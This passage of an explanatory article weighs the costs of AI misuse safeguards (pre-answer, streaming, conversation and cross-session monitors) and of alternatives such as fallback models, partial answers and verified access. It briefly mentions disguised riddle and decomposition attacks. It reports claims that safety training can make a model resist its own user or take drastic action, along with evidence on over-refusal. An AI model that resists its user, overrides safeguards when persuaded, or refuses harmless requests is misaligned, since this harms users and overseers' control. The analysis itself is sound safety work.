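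A monitor that decodes such a letter before checking it could create a new problem, because any orders to move troops or gunpowder could look threatening without the date and the general's name. Keeping the user's original message beside the decoded text would help, as it did in the experiments on catching disguised attacks.

There is less evidence on riddles and role-play, but the difficulty is similar. A chemistry teacher might write a riddle about an acid for a quiz, and Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an attack with a similar riddle. The teacher wants the name of the acid while the attacker wants instructions for making something, but this difference may appear only in the answer. A prompt classifier trained to block coded communication could stop the teacher's riddle before the model answers. An exchange classifier can take the answer into account, provided its threshold for the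 prompt alone is high enough to let the riddle through.

### What each kind of check costs

A check that runs before the model answers has the least evidence, and if it wrongly blocks a request, the user gets no answer at all. In the novel example, it might block a request for a study guide because study guides often reveal endings, even though this reader wanted only the first three chapters. The user may be able to rephrase the request, but an honest person who doesn't know why it was refused may give up.

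Checking while the model answers can avoid that mistake, and the delay can be too short to notice, as it was with SentGuard. But false alarms can be more disruptive at this stage, because the user may lose a nearly complete answer. In Agents' Last Exam, some tasks switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 partway through. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model did the work.

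Monitors that follow a conversation can do more damage with each mistake. When TurnGate wrongly blocks a reply, it also ends the conversation, so an innocent user could lose an hour of work.

The main drawback of longer records is reduced privacy, even for people whom no monitor flags. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar or greater capability, including traffic through other companies' platforms. The company says it logs every time a person reads the data, does not train new Claude models on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. It also expects the records to help it find and reduce false positives, so some users may get fewer refusals.

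The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the retention policy would have applied to its private questions. A hospital or law firm could have the same objection. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the records in the customer's own cloud, may resolve this objection for large organisations, but individual subscribers have no comparable option.

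| When the defence acts | What an innocent user may lose | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | The whole answer | People whose prompts resemble misuse |
| During the answer | A little time, or the rest of the answer | Everyone for the delay, flagged users for the interruption |
| During a conversation | The conversation and the work in it | Mostly people with long or technical tasks |
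| Across sessions | Privacy | Everyone whose data the provider keeps |

A provider that uses all four kinds of check imposes all four burdens on users with innocent requests, although later checks may allow it to make the early ones less strict.

### Alternatives to a flat refusal

Fable 5's fallback, which diverts some requests to a weaker model, is one alternative. The weaker model did well on GPQA Diamond, where the two models' combined score of 93.18% was the second highest that Vals AI had recorded, so the switch may make little difference to a student with a science question. It matters more in research, where the user may need abilities that the weaker model lacks. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for tasks that the safeguards diverted, though part of this gap may reflect differences between the tasks.

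A fallback protects against misuse only if the weaker model gives an attacker much less help, so the provider has to reassess the fallback whenever that model changes. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a refusal rather than the weaker model's answer unless they turn the fallback on.

Partial answers, which OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages, can give users more of what they need than a refusal would. A chatbot asked about snake venom could explain how captopril works without describing how to extract a toxin. Partial answers work best when a single request has both safe and dangerous parts. In a decomposition attack, a partial answer may be the piece the attacker wants.

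Clarifying questions suit requests that are ambiguous by accident. If a student asks how not to bomb a test, an unsure model could ask what they mean, and the student would lose only a few seconds. But an attacker can lie, and some models in the Talos logs took little persuading. The question can also help attackers by revealing which detail caused suspicion. Providers can reasonably use clarifying questions to find out what someone wants, but need other evidence to establish who they are.

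Verified access provides some of that evidence. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and at launch Anthropic offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's later Life Sciences Verification Program gives biology professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards. If professionals accounted for half of the 10,000 false flags in the opening example, verifying and exempting them all would remove 5,000 without relaxing the checks on anyone else.

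This is the strongest alternative for people whose work regularly resembles misuse. Like other identity checks, though, it requires users to give up some privacy, and it excludes anyone who can't qualify, which may include students and independent researchers. It also creates accounts worth stealing. A provider can limit that risk by removing only the safeguards that interfere with a person's work. Anthropic planned to do this for biologists, whose version of Fable 5 would keep its cybersecurity safeguards.

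### Could strict safety training make models behave worse elsewhere?

These defences might harm innocent users in ways other than refusing their requests. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, simeon_c (November 2026) argued that training a model to resist every attempt at misuse can make it behave badly towards honest users. On this view, a model that must withstand persistent and skilful manipulation becomes paranoid about anything close to a forbidden subject, and may then resist its own user or take drastic action. The post recommends removing most cybersecurity safeguards. For biology, it recommends keeping separate classifiers but removing the safeguards trained into the model.

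The main evidence for the argument is one incident, in which simeon_c's cofounder received what amounted to a refusal from an AI system. The other evidence is the number of recent incidents involving cybersecurity tests. But models in those tests have hacking tools and instructions to attack something, so harmful behaviour would be more likely there whatever its cause.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too (over-refusal), as ordinary fine-tuning did in the HARC experiments. But both HARC and Tülu 3's later training reduced over-refusal with little or no loss of resistance to harmful requests. Over-refusal therefore seems to depend on how developers train the model, and isn't an unavoidable result of making it stricter. None of these experiments measured whether models deceived users or resisted their control.

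Anthropic's assessment found that Mythos 5 showed little misaligned behaviour, similar to Opus 4.8, and the company expected the same of Fable 5 because it has the same underlying model. This is some evidence against a large general effect, but it is a poor test of simeon_c's claim. An overall score could miss a problem that occurs only near forbidden subjects. The assessment also counts cooperation with misuse as misaligned behaviour, so stricter training could improve that part of the score while making another part worse.

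In the post, simeon_c proposes two more direct tests. One would give a model tasks ranging from unrelated to cybersecurity to very close to it, and measure whether misbehaviour increases as the tasks get closer. The other would compare versions of a model with different amounts of safety training, each with and without an outside filter. The second test matters because most of the monitors described here run outside the model and don't change what it has learned. The post suggests that even a filter could make a model paranoid, since it can end the model's work at any moment, but simeon_c holds this view only weakly and offers no experiment to support it.

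The post also proposes that developers estimate what share of serious cyberattacks already use closed models, and remove those models' safeguards if the share exceeds half. That share would not settle whether the safeguards are worth keeping, because it would count the attacks that got past them but not the ones they prevented. A high share could mean that the safeguards are useless, or that many more attacks would happen without them.
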